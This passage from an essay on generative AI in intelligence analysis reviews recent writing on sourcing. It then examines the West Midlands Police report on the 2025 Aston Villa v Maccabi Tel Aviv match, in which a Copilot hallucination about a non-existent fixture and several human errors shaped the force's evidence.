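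The same issue carries a more urgent article, *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst. He argues that generative AI increases the pressure for radical change in how agencies work. He proposes "software-defined intelligence", with six components and a series of investments and policy changes, and warns that the US agencies could become obsolete before they know it.

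The warning deserves to be taken seriously, since officials can now get a fluent answer from a commercial chatbot in seconds. An agency can't beat the chatbot on speed alone, but unlike the chatbot, it has secret reporting and knows how far to trust each source. If the agency speeds up by leaving out how far each source can be trusted, its product will look much like the chatbot's.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the best argument that AI could improve sourcing. It points out that finished reports already omit most of the analyst's work, including the rival hypotheses she considered and the biases she weighed in her sources, because nobody had time to record it or room to print it. With well-designed tools, an analyst could record each step as she works, and the agency could deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of a short summary.

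The history supports the first half of this argument. Analysts stripped the sourcing from the Iraq estimate without software, and a log would have let investigators find every judgment that relied on Curveball. The second half depends on who reads the log. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' test, a detailed breakdown of the evidence did not lead researchers to edit more. A minister with little time will still want a one-paragraph summary, and the person or software that writes it can leave out the caveats. The log is more likely to help reviewers and inspectors, who have time to use it.

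Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that the agencies have adopted, because it does work that only people used to do, such as summarising and proposing hypotheses. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, considers it well suited to filtering large datasets for relevant information. She also distinguishes between evaluating how someone produced a piece of intelligence and evaluating whether the information is reliable. When a model is used, evaluating how the intelligence was produced also has to cover what the software did to the text before the analyst saw it.

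Most analysts get little training in judging what AI outputs represent, according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for analysts who combine all kinds of sources. It argues that they don't need to know how to build or run AI tools, but do need enough technical knowledge to make that judgment. For summaries, an analyst mainly needs to know where the software can lose an attribution or a caveat.

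None of these writers reports a test of a working system on real intelligence. The closest thing to a survey of results is the July 2026 review of AI for open-source intelligence, which found no published system that fully met the standard of traceable claims and calibrated confidence. Research is also lacking on models that run structured analytic techniques. The trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses all tested people, and there seems to be no published trial in which a model filled in the matrix for an intelligence problem and researchers checked whether it gave three copies of one report three separate rows. A model could fill in a large matrix in moments, but if it miscounted the sources, the table would be wrong and still look more rigorous than the summary it replaced.

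### The match that never took place

The best-documented failure comes from West Midlands Police. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, were to play Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel on 6 November 2025. The force assessed the risk for the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the police, the council and others to advise on safety at sports grounds. The group was considering whether the visiting fans could attend.

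Sir Andy Cooke, the Chief Inspector of Constabulary for England and Wales, examined that assessment at the Home Secretary's request. He gave his preliminary views in a letter of 14 January 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and said they might change as more information arrived. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee held its own inquiry and published its findings in February as *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

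The force at first planned for the visiting fans to attend. It changed its position after holding a video call with Dutch police on 1 October and reviewing official Dutch reports on the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. It then expanded its written case in stages.

| Date in October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7th | Officers briefed the advisory group orally, with no material inaccuracy apart from one about burning flags |
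| 9th | The group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans |
| 10th | The senior officer in charge replied with a letter containing several inaccurate claims |
| 16th | Officers briefed the group again, without repeating those claims, and it advised giving the visiting club no tickets |
| 24th | After public criticism, the group met again with a longer written report from the police |

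The chair had asked for the material for the meeting on 24 October to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The report stated that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but that match never took place.

Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Craig Guildford, then the Chief Constable, had told the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that the claim came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. On 12 January he wrote to the committee that it had come from Copilot.

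The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first. By 6 January others in the force knew, but he still had not heard when he gave evidence that day. The committee concluded that he had not misled it on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". As with the doubts about Curveball, information known inside the organisation did not reach the person speaking for it.

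The claim about the match was a fabrication with no source, and it was laundered when the force put it in a report meant to set out the information and intelligence behind its assessment. A reader who saw the claim in a chatbot's answer might have looked up the fixture, but members of the advisory group saw it as a statement from the police, who normally have better information than they do. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the group would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation, but thought it should have challenged the evidence more, since much of what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record.

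### Separating the model's errors from people's

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report of 24 October.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli army | The writer had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
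| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted Muslim and pro-Palestinian individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police reported that fans had pulled down one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver; attackers also damaged other taxis |
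| They threw members of the public into the river | Other people, apparently pro-Palestinian, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Copilot produced the first error, but a person seems to have produced the second, the figure of 5,000 for the Dutch deployment. Guildford called that figure a "professional assumption". The force's own records of the video call put the deployment at about 2,000, and the Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris involving Israel's national team.

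The origin of the other six is less clear. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot, but it did not publish which ones. It also concluded that an AI search had supplied some of the information in the letter of 10 October, which included a claim that people had ended up in the river. Either a model or an officer reading quickly could have reversed the roles of victim and attacker in the canal incident.

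The pattern of errors suggests that people played a large part even where a model supplied the words. Apart from the invented match, nearly every mistake made the disorder look worse or put more of the blame on Maccabi's fans. Cooke attributed the force's overstatement to confirmation bias about how these fans would behave. A leading question to a chatbot can also produce a one-sided answer, so confirmation bias and the chatbot may both have contributed. Officers used several of the claims despite having official Dutch reports that contradicted them.

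### How the force handled its sources

The force had a dedicated structure for checking intelligence. Cooke found that some of the material in the report of 24 October never went through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the document. The force therefore later relied on some material it had not validated. Checking a list of past fixtures would have been enough to expose the invented match.

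Cooke also could not establish what the Dutch police had said in the call on 1 October, which nobody recorded. The officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and then threw the notes away. The email is the only record from his side, and other people's accounts differ from it. The Dutch police were the only outside witness to the club's behaviour that the force consulted, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries.

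The written report then made it harder to see who had said what, because it mixed what the Dutch police had said on the call with material that officers had collected from other sources during planning. When *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the report in November, they did not recognise parts of it, which Cooke thought unsurprising for a document that drew on several sources. But Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that he was confident in what his officer had "documented from the Dutch police", and he suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch to change their story. If Copilot supplied some of those claims, as the committee's evidence indicates, he was crediting a foreign police force with a chatbot's output, much as an unknown informant's claim can gain authority when a partner service repeats it.

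One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had also based its main messages to the media on the report, so its errors were repeated in public statements. The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, whose job is to hold the Chief Constable to account, told the Home Affairs Committee that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence. His confidence rested on Guildford's, so it was not an independent assessment, though it might have looked like one.

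Better-sourced information received less attention. In September the force had obtained intelligence, which it rated as high-confidence, of serious tension in Birmingham over the match. It also had information that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". According to the committee, the police focused instead on the danger from Maccabi's fans when they presented their case to the advisory group. An official who read the force's account would have been misled about the balance of the evidence as well as individual facts.

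The invented match probably had little effect on the ban. The advisory group first advised against visiting fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the report that mentioned West Ham, and Cooke found that the briefing that day did not repeat the inaccuracies in the earlier letter. But he thought those inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. He also accepted that the match was high-risk and that there had been significant disorder in Amsterdam. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the police.

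The false claims mattered more at the meeting on 24 October, which the chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". By then the force was under pressure to justify a decision that the group had already taken, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the process had given the force the opportunity to "further harden" its evidence. An agency may be tempted to use a language model when, as here, it already has a conclusion and needs supporting detail quickly.

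A ban on such tools is a weak defence, because the use of Copilot in Birmingham was already unauthorised. The ban may even have given people a reason not to mention where the claim came from. Under a requirement like ICD 206's, with a numbered source for every claim, the author would have had to cite Microsoft Copilot for the match, find a real record of it, or remove it before the report went out.
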